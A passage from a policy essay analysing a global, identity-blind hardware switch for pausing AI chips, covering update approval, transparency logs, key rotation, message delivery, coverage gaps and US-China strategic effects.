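The manufacturer could no longer update chips on its own if they accepted updates only with the signers' approval. The most detailed proposals for this come from three reports on Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG), the guarantee-processor design. The first, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), leaves open who would control the rules, with options ranging from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

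*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a procedure for approving updates by k of n parties. The chip hashes the new file, counts the valid signatures from different authorized parties, and accepts the file if there are at least k. Small changes, such as a new value within an allowed range, could need fewer signatures than a replacement of the whole system. The chip does not check what the update does, so k authorized parties who agree on a targeted update can install it.

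*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that if a majority of votes were enough to approve an update, states could collude to slow down a type of chip used mainly by one country. The report therefore expects major states to insist on a veto, and bases its main proposal on unanimous approval by a small group. It also says that when an update needs k of n votes, a country needs at least n − k votes to block it, but the correct number is n − k + 1. If an update needs five of seven votes, a country needs three to block it, because with only two, the other five can still approve it.

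Buterin's scheme has three signers, so it could require all of them to approve each firmware update. No government could then use an update against a country that controlled one of the signatures, but countries that controlled none would have no veto. A signer could also block an urgent fix, perhaps because its own government was exploiting the flaw.

The FlexHEG proposal gives each firmware version a limited lifetime, such as three months, after which the chip locks unless its owner installs a newer one. Such an expiry date would have contained Nvidia's mistake. A majority could extend the current version's lifetime, so that one state can't shut down every chip by refusing to sign a new version. The report also considers keeping that veto, so that AI development could continue only with every major party's consent. Buterin's weekly signatures would have the same effect.

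Extensions create their own loophole. If all the approvers signed a stricter version, enough of them could still secretly extend the old one for their own data centres, and the chips there could not detect that a newer version existed. The report suggests keeping each approver's private key in hardware that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting files, but leaves the details to further research.

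Proof of publication would not close this loophole by itself. Every owner can use a published weekly message, but only owners who still have the old firmware can use a published extension of it, because rollback protection prevents the others from returning to it. An army could delay installing the stricter version until its competitors had installed it, then publish the extension openly and be the only one to benefit.

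Petrie and Aarne describe a rule that would help: each licence states the lowest firmware version that may use it. The weekly message could read "epoch 412: run, minimum version 7". An army's chips running version 6 would then stop, along with any others that had not been updated. This rule makes access to updates as important as access to the message. If the manufacturer authorized each installation separately, as Apple does, it could withhold version 7 from country Y, and the general message would stop only that country's chips. To prevent this, every owner must be able to install the update from a public copy without permission. Petrie and Aarne note that updates and licences can travel by any channel, so even a data centre with no internet connection could receive them.

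### Logs and witnesses

People are less likely to order a targeted update if they can't hide it. According to transparency.dev, a site about public records of software releases, a digital signature alone is not enough reason to trust software. A signature proves who approved a file, but not that other people received the same one. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (Hof and Carle, 2017) describes a public log built for APT, a widely used tool for installing Linux software. The log can detect backdoors aimed at particular users, and it creates no extra work for the software's maintainers.

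A log that exposes the culprit weeks after an update has disabled a chip does little good, so the chip should refuse any update until others have seen it. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) presents CoSi, a system designed for this purpose. A group of independent witnesses checks and logs each statement, and their signatures are combined into one. In a test of the prototype, more than 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in under two seconds.

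If a gate required signatures from half of 8,000 witnesses, plotters would need 4,000 accomplices, compared with seven in the small log described earlier. The gate would need to store the witnesses' public keys, which at 32 bytes each come to 256 kilobytes. Some witnesses would leave or lose their keys over the life of a chip, so the list of keys would itself need updates.

The Apple case influenced this work. CyberScoop reports that Bryan Ford's research team released a collective signing tool after the San Bernardino shooting, and that a later system, Chainiac, builds on it. An iPhone with this protection would reject software made for one person under a secret court order unless thousands of witnesses had signed it.

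*CHAINIAC* (Nikitin, Kokoris Kogias and colleagues, 2017) adds independent computers that rebuild each release from its source code and compare the results. Its log also lets a device that has missed many releases verify the newest one without going through all the others, which would suit a chip coming out of storage. The automated process took an average of five minutes per release of a Debian Linux package. In a simulation with real release data, devices used a fifth of the bandwidth they would have needed to check every update themselves.

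Witnesses prevent secret updates, but they will sign an openly discriminatory one unless their rules require them to refuse it. A government willing to block country Y in public could log such an update, wait for the signatures and install it. The release rules must therefore specify what an update may contain.

### When the same code treats chips differently

Requiring every chip to receive the same file would not prevent targeting. The file could contain an instruction such as "if the serial number begins with 7, stop", so only some of the chips running it would stop. The rule would still exclude Apple's approach of signing for one chip's ID (ECID), and it would let owners check that they have the right version by comparing hashes.

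A gate that reads the serial number fails the identity-blind test even when every chip runs an identical copy. The manufacturer could also keep the targeting out of the code by putting the list of serial numbers in a separate settings file. Petrie and Aarne suggest easier approval for small parameter changes, which would be risky here because changing one number could turn "block nobody" into "block country Y".

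The rule is harder to apply across different chip models because older and newer models may need different firmware. If a manufacturer designs a model for one country's market, that model's firmware is effectively specific to that country. The gate's code would therefore have to be separate from the rest of the firmware and identical across models, with the same minimum version for all.

Published source code would let outsiders find the instruction about serial numbers. They would also need reproducible builds, which means that anyone who compiles the source gets exactly the same file. Otherwise, a company could publish harmless source code and distribute a file made from something else. Experts would still have to read and understand the code, because rebuilding it would not expose a deliberate flaw, which can look like an ordinary programming error.

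The gate would be safer if the processor that runs its code had no wires to anything that identifies the chip. Inspectors would need to check this only once, in the silicon, because no later update could add a wire. The processor would still need protection from firmware elsewhere in the chip, which might read the serial number and send it to the processor disguised as part of a message.

A hardware limit of this kind is more practical than a written ban on unfair updates. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers rules about future rules and concludes that an update that disadvantages a particular state would be difficult to define in precise technical terms. The hardware limit depends on a much narrower question, which is whether a wire connects the serial number to the gate.

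### A waiting period and the right to refuse

Experts need time to read an update before chips install it. The gate could enforce a waiting period without a clock by counting epochs. For example, if the signers logged version 7 in epoch 412, the gate might accept it only after loading a message from epoch 416 or later. Epochs would stop during a pause, so no new update could take effect. The signers therefore could not exempt an army by issuing an update after the pause began.

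However, a correction reveals the fault, because anyone can compare the old and new versions and work out what was wrong. Usually the attackers are outsiders, and owners are eager to install the correction. But the owner of an AI chip that stops during a pause may be the attacker, and would have good reason to leave the fault in place.

This also limits the value of letting owners refuse updates. Owners could refuse an update that blocked their country's chips, if they noticed in time, but that wouldn't prevent an exemption, because the favoured army would accept the update that granted it. Petrie and Aarne conclude that voluntary updates are enough if chips only have to report which rules they follow, but not if everyone has to obey new rules.

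The report on international security calls the same arrangement a ratchet because, if owners install only updates that benefit them, the rules can become more permissive but never stricter. Owners would not have to fear a later demand that their chips "phone home", but nobody could force them to fix a flaw in the first version.

The FlexHEG reports also propose a fallback that no update could revoke. A chip with expired firmware would keep running at reduced speed or run only small jobs. If country Y lost access to updates, its hospitals and universities might still be able to use their chips. The fallback would also weaken a global pause. If every chip could always run at 5% of its normal speed, a pause could cut computing by at most 95%. A flaw in the fallback would be especially serious, because nobody could correct it without the owner's cooperation.

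### What Apple's cloud service protects

Apple made "non-targetability" a formal requirement when it launched Private Cloud Compute, a service for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone, in 2024. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* defines this to mean that an attacker should not be able to target particular users' data without attempting a broad compromise of the whole system, which would probably be detected. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) called this a "really interesting design idea" that nobody had previously applied to machine learning.

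Several measures keep an attacker from sending a chosen person's request to a server that the attacker controls:

- The phone leaves information that identifies the user out of the part of the request that directs it to a server.
- A relay run by another company hides the phone's network address.
- The phone proves that it may use the service with a single-use credential. Apple makes it with a blind signature, which means that it signs the credential without seeing it and can't recognise it later.
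- The phone encrypts the request for a small set of servers. The system that proposes the set doesn't know who the user is, and auditors can check its choices statistically.

Apple protects the hardware and software of its Private Cloud Compute servers separately. It photographs the components at high resolution before sealing each server, and an outside observer watches the checks after the server arrives at the data centre. Apple records fingerprints of all the software in a public log, and phones send data only to servers that can prove they run software from the log. Apple also posts regular audit reports on how it prepares and checks the servers, the latest for a period that ended on 30 April 2026. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers rewards to people who find flaws.

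An AI-chip scheme could borrow some of this, such as the relay and the blind signatures, which would help owners submit their chips' nonces anonymously. But Apple protects the users of the service, not the servers. Each server has its own certificate, and Apple approves code for each specific server. If AI chips received updates the same way, the manufacturer could give every chip different software, as long as it listed each version in the log.

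The phones enforce the rules by withholding their data from a suspicious server. A data centre full of AI chips has no such independent party, so the gate itself would have to block the update. Apple can also wait up to 90 days after logging a software image's fingerprint before publishing the image. Researchers might therefore be able to confirm what ran only after it had been running for weeks, which would be too late for a country whose chips had stopped.

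In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres and Nvidia's AI chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a ledger that lists all the hardware and that nobody can secretly edit. For components that could leak users' data, the proof of what software is running must rest on at least two independent suppliers. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer. It alone still approves the software, which may be adequate for customers who trust Apple, but a scheme for governments that distrust each other could not leave approval to one American company.

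### Replacing a signer's key

A signer may have to replace its key if somebody steals it or the signature method becomes unsafe. Petrie and Aarne treat replacing a key as another kind of update, one that can change who approves later updates and how many approvals they need. A single approved update could therefore transfer control of the chips to somebody else.

Even an honest change of keys can divide the chips into two groups. Suppose signer 2 makes a new key and only some chips receive it. The other two signers keep their keys and sign every week. Signer 2 can then choose among four results:

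| Signer 2 signs with | Chips that have only the old key | Chips that have only the new key |
|---|---|---|
| Both keys | run | run |
| The old key only | run | stop |
| The new key only | stop | run |
| Neither key | stop | stop |

Signer 2 could now stop either group of chips without stopping the other. If the chips without the new key all belonged to country Y, leaving out one signature would shut down country Y's chips, and the public message would not mention any country. The same division could appear by accident if some owners were slow to update.

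The weekly message could deliver the key change instead. Suppose every chip already contained the same list of spare public keys. One week's message would add "signer 2: next key", and the gate would accept that week's permission only if it also applied the change. All running chips would then switch keys at the same time. A chip taken out of storage would have to load that message before any later one, so the signers would need to keep it public for as long as the chips lasted. Naming a key from a fixed list also leaves less room for a hidden signal than sending a new key.

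If signer 2 had lost its old key, it could sign the change with the next key on the list, because the gate would already have that key stored. Without spare keys, the scheme would need some other way to recover, such as letting any two signers replace the third's key. That would remove each signer's power to start a pause, because if one signer refused to authorize the chips, the other two could replace its key with one of their own and continue.

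### One bug and one stolen key in five years

Suppose a scheme runs for 260 weeks. In week 90, a researcher finds that a slightly altered copy of the weekly message makes the gate allow 52 weeks of work instead of one. In week 180, signer 2 discovers that somebody has copied its private key. The timeline below assumes that the gate is updatable and has spare keys, that all three signers approve each update, and that updates are subject to a public log and a four-week wait.

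| Week | What happens | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | The researcher tells the signers privately | Few people know how to exploit the bug |
| 91 | The signers approve version 2 and log it with its source code | Any owner can find the bug by comparing versions |
| 95 | Gates begin to accept version 2 | Owners who want the correction install it |
| 99 | The weekly message requires version 2 | Chips without it get no further permission |
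| 150 | Chips whose owners exploited the bug in week 98 use up their allowance | The bug no longer helps anyone |
| 180 | Signer 2 discovers the theft | The thief can't authorize chips without the other two signers |
| 181 | The weekly message moves signer 2 to its next key | Running chips change together, and stored chips can follow later |

If the signers began a pause in week 100 and the owners of 5% of the chips had exploited the bug, those chips would run until week 150 while the other 95% stopped. Without the waiting period, the signers could have required version 2 in week 95, and the last of these chips would have stopped in week 146, so most of the delay comes from the bug itself. The signers could give owners less warning by keeping the source code private until everyone had installed the fix, but then every owner would have to accept code that no outsider had read.

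If nobody could update the gate, the bug would remain in every chip already made. If corrected chips left the factory a year after the discovery, in week 142, and covered computing power doubled every year, the faulty chips would still provide about 21% of that power by week 260. If all their owners exploited the bug, a pause that began then would cut covered computing power by only 79% in its first year, below Buterin's minimum of 90%. The stolen key would not cause this problem, because the list of spare keys would already be in the chips.

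A manufacturer that could update the gate on its own might correct the bug within days, but it could just as quickly replace signer 2's key and send the new key to everyone except the owners in country Y. Nobody would notice a difference as long as signer 2 signed with both keys. In any of the remaining 80 weeks, however, signer 2 could stop country Y's chips by leaving out the old signature.

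## How one country or firm could still be shut down or hit harder

Suppose inspectors have confirmed that the gate is identity-blind, that nothing else in the chip can stop it selectively, and that every owner can install the same updates. The signers can then only choose, each week, whether all covered chips run or all stop. A government that wants to stop one country's or one firm's chips has to act outside the chip. It could keep the signed message from reaching those chips, or use the power it already has over electricity, money and trade. It could also push for a pause that stops everyone, if its rival would lose more than it would.

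### Keeping the message from one site

The weekly message is hard to block because it is so short. Buterin doesn't give its size, but an estimate based on the formats described earlier is 110 bytes, made up of 14 for the text "epoch 412: run" and 96 for three BLS signatures combined into one. That fits in a single mobile-phone text message, which holds 140 bytes. Somebody could also read it out over the telephone as 220 letters and digits.

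The other designs need more data. The table gives rough data sizes for a whole site and the time each would take to send at 300 bits a second, a rate that a simple shortwave radio link can carry.

| What the site must receive each week | Size | Time at 300 bits a second | Must the site send something first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message with one combined signature | 110 bytes | 3 seconds | No |
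| Plain message with three post-quantum signatures of 2,420 bytes each | 7.3 kilobytes | 3 minutes | No |
| Plain message with proof from a log and seven witnesses | about 1 kilobyte | under 30 seconds | No |
| Plain message with proof from Ethereum's committees | about 150 kilobytes | about 67 minutes | No |
| Batched nonces, if the owner combines all its chips into one tree | about 1 kilobyte | under 30 seconds | Yes |

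Even the Ethereum proof is small enough to broadcast by satellite or carry into a country on a memory card. Anyone who receives a copy can pass it on, so each week a blocker has to keep every copy out of the country.

States have fought over communication routes before. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) recounts that Britain had a near monopoly on the communications behind international trade before the First World War, and that Germany developed wireless in response to Britain's hold on submarine cables. Today about 300 submarine cables carry 97% of internet traffic between continents. In 2008 a ship's anchor cut two of them off Egypt, and much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia went down. A similar outage would disrupt most businesses, but a data centre could still receive a 110-byte authorization by radio.

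Even when blocking fails, delay can reduce a site's computing. If the gate has a clock and the signers publish each message only as its week begins, a site that depends on a courier who takes a day loses a seventh of its computing. The signers could publish two days early to prevent this, but then a decision to pause could take two days longer to have an effect.

Batched nonces are easier to block because the site has to submit an entry before the deadline and then collect the answer, so a courier would need to make two trips a week. The design in which chips get the date from time servers is even easier to block. The gate discards answers that take too long, so a courier would be too slow, and a site that lost its live connection would stop once its chips needed to check the date again. The designs that do most to prevent hoarding therefore make it easier to cut off a single site.

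A government has a much better chance of blocking messages inside its own borders, where it can jam radios and search visitors, but it can more simply cut off the electricity there. Blocking is a more realistic threat from a company that houses another firm's chips, because it may control the only cable into the room. The chips' owner would then want its own receiver and the right to send staff in with a disk.

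### Stopping chips without touching the gate

An AI data centre needs a large supply of electricity from outside as well as a weekly message. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in its *Huawei Horinger* profile that the chips and other computing equipment at one site in Inner Mongolia use 170 megawatts. A government can order the grid operator to disconnect a site of that size, or get a court to order the owner to switch it off. Neither method relies on a mechanism in the chip, but both work only where that government's orders are obeyed.

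Sanctions reach further. Farrell and Newman point out that many of the penalties the United States reimposed on Iran in 2018 applied to foreign firms that might have no presence in America. The penalties worked because so much of the world's finance depends on American institutions. Banks also depend on SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions and by 2016 served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. A data centre that could not pay for electricity, repairs or staff would eventually close, even if it kept receiving the weekly message.

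Another way to put pressure on one country is through its suppliers. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In April 2025 the US government required licences even for exports of the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports an estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in semiconductor supply as the United States. Withholding chips, spare parts or software support usually works slowly, though, because existing chips keep running and the owner loses capacity only as they fail or fall behind new models.

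Closing a cloud account is much faster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a supercomputer's location doesn't determine who uses it, because customers can rent many of them remotely. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. In April 2026, US export controls still generally allowed Chinese customers to rent chips outside China, subject to some restrictions. A government could end these rentals by ordering the provider to close the accounts, and the chips would keep running for other customers.

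A government could also require chips to include a second control, such as a licence check, and to run only if both that control and the global gate allowed it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* lists operating licences and location restrictions among its "discretionary" enforcement mechanisms. A chip with both a global gate and a licence check would fail the identity-blind test, even though the gate alone would pass.

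The global scheme removes none of these powers. It strengthens them slightly, because a data centre that could previously run in isolation now needs a message each week. None of these powers can exempt a covered chip from a pause.

### Chips that keep running in a pause

A pause can favour one side even if every gate works, because some chips have no gate. Suppose state A has 100 units of computing power, 95% of it in gated chips, and state B has 20 units, 50% of it in gated chips. When the signers withhold the message, A can still use 5 units and B can still use 10, so A goes from having five times as much computing power as B to having half as much.

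A state with C units, of which a fraction f is covered, keeps C × (1 − f). Because A started with five times as much as B, it would stay ahead only if its uncovered share were more than a fifth of B's. If half of B's chips were uncovered, A would need to leave more than 10% of its own uncovered.

Some chips would escape coverage, including those made before the scheme began. Stanford HAI reports that global AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, faster than the annual doubling in the earlier examples. If that continued and every new chip had a gate, the older chips would provide about 9% of the total after two years and less than 1% after four. But if export controls kept a country from buying new chips, it would continue to rely on its old ones, and a pause would hardly affect it.

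Domestic designs are a more lasting problem, because a state that makes its own chips can leave out the gate. Ansari warns that hardware controls are practical while a few manufacturers dominate the industry, but that this period may last only about as long as it takes to develop and deploy the controls. A state could also keep ungated chips for its army, openly or in secret.

Buterin's scheme excludes consumer hardware by design. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce AI agreements, also excludes consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, and leaves open whether they could be used to break the rules. B's ten remaining units might be useful even if they were spread across many sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that distributed training could let several groups of, say, 5,000 chips carry out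 a large training run together.

In the same way, a pause could hit one company harder than another even if nobody targeted it. A firm that bought all its chips after the scheme began would lose all its computing power, while an established competitor with half its computing power in older chips would keep that half.

A could protect its lead by leaving more of its own chips uncovered, but that would weaken the pause. To keep a five-to-one lead over B's ten units, A would need 50 uncovered units, and the two states' combined computing would fall by only half. Raising B's coverage to 95% would be better, because it would leave B one unit against A's five and cut the combined total by 95%. But B would have to put gates in its domestic chips and let inspectors confirm it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes that major states are reluctant to accept significant limits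 without credible assurances that their competitors will do the same. Here the assurance has to cover chips without gates as well as chips with them.

### The United States and China

The example is close to current estimates. According to Epoch AI's October 2026 figures, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, a ratio of about seven to one. An older Epoch AI estimate, for May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters and China 15%, or five to one. The two estimates measure different things, so the change does not necessarily mean that China fell behind. Federal Reserve (2026) staff, who use Epoch AI's cluster data, add that its figures for China cover only verified systems and are best read as lower bounds.

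China's domestic chips matter most for the comparison. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites a projection by the market researcher TrendForce that domestic suppliers will have about half of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. The 50% in the table below is an assumption, because the projection covers one year's sales rather than all the chips in use. The table applies the formula to the invented states and the two real ones, with the world's total computing power set at 100 units for the real cases.

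| Case | Larger state, before and during a pause | Smaller state, before and during a pause | Who leads during the pause | Cut in their combined computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 95% covered, B 50% | 100 → 5 | 20 → 10 | B, 2 to 1 | 87.5% |
| A 90% covered, B 50% | 100 → 10 | 20 → 10 | Neither | 83% |
| Both 95% covered | 100 → 5 | 20 → 1 | A, 5 to 1 | 95% |
| US 95% covered, China 50% | 72 → 3.6 | 10 → 5 | China, 1.4 to 1 | 90% |
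| US 90% covered, China 50% | 72 → 7.2 | 10 → 5 | US, 1.4 to 1 | 85% |
| US 95% covered, China 70% | 72 → 3.6 | 10 → 3 | US, 1.2 to 1 | 92% |

Small changes in coverage decide which country has more computing left. With China half covered, the United States would fall behind once its own coverage passed about 93%. If the rest of the world, which has 18 units, were also 95% covered, the fourth case would leave 9.5 units running worldwide. That would be a 90.5% cut, which is within Buterin's target, and China would have slightly more than half of the remaining computing.

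Other evidence suggests that China could not rely on domestic chips to this extent. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce the equivalent of about 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, and Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million. If 95% of Nvidia's output had gates, the remaining 5% would still exceed Huawei's entire output. Huawei has also depended on stockpiled and smuggled foreign parts, especially high-bandwidth memory. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

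Huawei could still benefit during a pause, because its chips are concentrated in one country, while the Nvidia chips that still run might be scattered across many. The Horinger data centre, which uses Huawei's Ascend chips, has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. If Colossus 2 contained only covered chips, a pause would shut it down while Horinger kept running.

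Smuggling would be less of a problem for a global switch than for export controls, because a smuggled chip with a gate would still accept the public message each week and stop during a pause, even if nobody knew where it was. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025 (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of the country's total.

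The scheme would also need more than one manufacturer to take part. Nvidia's chips provide as much as two-thirds of installed AI computing power, according to Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026), so if only Nvidia built in the gate, a pause would cut computing power by at most that share. The chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves would keep running, giving those two companies a large advantage over firms that buy from Nvidia.

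### Who gains from a veto

These differences become dangerous when a state that would gain from a pause can start one. Buterin's scheme requires all three signatures, so B would only need to influence one signer. That signer could refuse to sign and give reasons that sounded responsible, and B would go from having a fifth of A's computing power to having twice A's.

The signer could also keep the pause going. Buterin has in mind a pause of one to two years, but nothing in the gate ends it after that. The chips stay idle until all three signers agree, so the last one to agree could demand something in return.

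Requiring only two of the three signatures would remove this individual veto. The probabilities in the table assume that each signer independently fails to sign in one week out of a thousand, for example because it loses a key or misses a deadline.

| | All three signatures | Any two of three |
|---|---|---|
| Signers who must refuse to start a pause | 1 | 2 |
| Signers who must agree to end it | 3 | 2 |
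| Signers needed for a secret exemption, without proof of publication | 3 | 2 |
| Chance of an accidental stop within five years | 54% | 0.08% |

Requiring two of three signatures is far more reliable in ordinary use than requiring all three, but it makes a pause harder to start in an emergency. If each signer independently had a 20% chance of deciding that the danger justified a pause, the chance of a pause would be 49% when all three signatures are required and only 10% when two are. The better choice depends on whether people fear a pause that comes too late more than one that somebody imposes for advantage.

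The lower threshold also makes exemptions easier, since a favoured army would need two corrupt signers instead of three. Proof of publication would prevent those two from keeping the exemption secret, but they could still end the pause for everyone over the third signer's objection. And if A influenced one signer and B another, the third would decide alone. The third signer might well be the non-military body Buterin wants included.

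A compromise would let one signer stop the chips for a limited time. The gate could normally require three signatures, but accept two if eight weeks had passed since the last full set. A single signer could then force an eight-week pause, and a longer pause would need a second signer's support. The gate would need a trustworthy clock to measure the eight weeks.

Where the signers have their offices also affects whether one government could stop the chips. Farrell and Newman argue that only states with physical or legal authority over a network's central points can exploit them, and that states must cooperate when those points are spread across several jurisdictions. A rule requiring two of three signatures would fit this pattern if each signer were in a different country, because a government would need help from a second country to stop the chips. If all three signatures were required, any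 one of the three governments could stop the chips alone, and adding a required signer in another country would give one more government that ability.

### When a global threat is still cheap

Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines Farrell and Newman's term "weaponized interdependence" as a condition in which an actor can gain a bargaining advantage by exploiting its position in a network that others can't easily leave. The actor can do this by watching what passes through the network, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or by cutting somebody off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

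The signers learn almost nothing from sending a plain weekly message, because the chips send nothing back. They would learn more from batched nonces, and could perhaps estimate how many chips each owner had running, unless owners submitted their entries anonymously.

A targeted switch and a global one differ most in their chokepoint effect. With a targeted switch, A could stop B's covered chips while its own continued to run. Carrying out the threat would do A little harm, so B would have reason to believe it even in a minor trade dispute. A could also stop a single company's chips for a week as a warning. With a global switch, A would have to stop its own chips and those of its allies as well. The political scientist Joseph Nye has made a similar argument about cyberattacks. In Farrell and Newman's summary, states whose systems are entangled are less likely to launch attacks that would also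 damage themselves.

The numbers for A and B show how uneven this restraint can be. In a global stop, A loses 95 units and B loses 10. A therefore loses 9.5 units for every unit it takes from B, while B loses only about 0.11 for every unit it takes from A.

| Type of switch | What A gives up per unit taken from B | What B gives up per unit taken from A |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 0 | 0 |
| Global, A 95% covered and B 50% | 9.5 | 0.11 |
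| Global, both 95% covered | 5 | 0.2 |

A would carry out the threat only if it cared 9.5 times as much about weakening B as about its own strength. B would need to care only roughly a ninth as much about weakening A as about its own strength. With a global switch, the leading state can no longer weaken its rival at little loss to itself, but the rival can still weaken the leading state at a fairly small loss.

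Raising B's coverage to 95% does not fully solve this. B would then lose 0.2 units for every unit A loses, nearly twice as much as before but still little, because B has fewer chips to lose. A stop would leave A's lead at five to one but cut the absolute gap from 80 units to four, so whether B would want one depends on whether it cares more about the ratio or the gap.

Counting units leaves out much of the harm a pause would do. B's hospitals and companies might depend heavily on its ten covered units, while its army used the uncovered ones. Its leaders would then have to weigh a serious economic loss at home against a military gain. A pause would also hurt a third state that had no AI chips if its businesses rented computing power from American cloud companies. A state would have less to fear from a pause if it had hoarded unused messages, or if it expected to lose a war unless it could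 quickly reduce its enemy's advantage.

B could also use the switch to respond to other kinds of pressure. Suppose A cut off B's supply of new chips, which a global scheme would not prevent. If B could influence one signer under the three-of-three rule, it could threaten to stop A's 95 units unless the exports resumed. A might then hesitate to use export controls at all, or it might refuse to build a switch that gave B this power.

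## Whether governments would keep a switch that cannot target

Governments already decide which countries, companies and customers may have AI chips, and a global switch would not help them do this. The United States matters most because its companies design most of the world's AI chips. Its government would have to require the gate, and keep requiring it for each new chip model.

### What a licence for each chip offers

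Researchers at two American policy institutes argued for telling chips apart. Onni Aarne and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed the offline licensing that Petrie later worked out in detail. Petrie designed the firmware version to make the chip as hard as possible for unapproved owners to use, with a licence that approved owners would hardly notice.

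Theft is the simplest example. A stolen chip with a global gate accepts the public message every week and works as well for the thief as it did for its owner. A stolen chip that needs its own licence stops when the current one runs out, after about a week in Petrie's example. If a $30,000 chip loses its value evenly over five years, that week of computing is worth about $115. A smuggler whose chips needed their own licences would have to keep sending the regulator false applications, whereas a smuggled chip with a global gate would run on the public message.

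Petrie suggests that licences could also let Nvidia and other manufacturers sell to customers whom export rules now exclude, because the US government could still stop the chips later. A global switch could not stop those customers' chips alone, so the government would still have to choose between allowing a sale and refusing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls, has asked for technical mechanisms to support them. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to make exported AI chips verify their location. A switch that ignored location would neither support the export controls nor help carry out the bill.

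But foreign buyers also know that device licences would let Washington turn off their chips. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had called for location tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had a back door. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or kill switches. Chinese companies have a reason to avoid licensed chips, so device licences would probably speed up the move to Chinese chips, which no American regulator could license. A global gate would give those companies less to fear, provided they trusted the inspectors.

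### The American rules of November 2026

Chinese companies have been getting round the export controls by using Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, many of them in Southeast Asia. Wright (2026), in *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China’s Remote Access to American AI Chips*, reports that the US Commerce Department announced rules against this on 16 November. The rules are meant to keep companies headquartered in "countries of concern", such as China and Russia, from training advanced models on advanced American chips. Overseas buyers will also need a licence to redirect American chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil.

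These rules make finer distinctions than a chip could. If two companies rent the same chip in Malaysia on alternate days, the rules could allow one to train an advanced model and forbid the other because its headquarters are in China. The gate can't identify the renter, so a regulator who refused the chip's licence would stop it for both companies. Only the cloud provider can distinguish between them, using its customer records. A government with this policy would therefore want controls on customers even if it already had licences for chips.

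The American government also singles out companies for help. Wright cites a Wall Street Journal report that the administration was preparing to name Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic among its "national champions", which could receive faster approval for chip exports.

The day after the rules appeared, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping its licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, which also reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the third quarter. Ending shipments does not affect the chips Chinese customers already have. If each chip needed its own licence, the US government could stop those too. With a global gate, the signers could stop them only by stopping chips in the United States as well.

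### Buterin's case for binding everyone

Buterin wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys" are in charge. A licensing agency requires that assumption, because it can use the same power against smugglers, political opponents or a competitor's customers. He also fears that Aschenbrenner's plan for an American lead could combine the dangers of an arms race with those of centralised control. If limits apply equally to everyone, a pause also binds whoever imposes it.

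The same essay contains a reason to doubt that governments would agree. Buterin writes that the world is becoming less cooperative and that many powerful actors now pursue their own interests more openly. He also calls a deliberate slowdown of technology unstable, because the advantage will go to whoever cheats most and can plausibly deny it.

Some people who most want to slow AI down would still want a way to hold back a particular rival. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for a slower pace but rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would instead pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly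 as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. A global switch could not slow China without also slowing the United States, so even a supporter of an international slowdown has a reason to keep targeted controls in reserve.

Companies also have money at stake. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these agreements include multi-year commitments, so a long pause could leave someone paying for idle chips.

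Rivals have nevertheless accepted equal limits before. *Who Can Say No?* gives the example of the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors into their missile sites. The treaty banned a class of missiles on both sides and gave neither side a switch that worked on the other's weapons. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it. Each government could leave the treaty by giving notice, but a government that wanted to leave Buterin's scheme would also have to replace its chips or find a way round their gates.

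### What happened to other neutral systems

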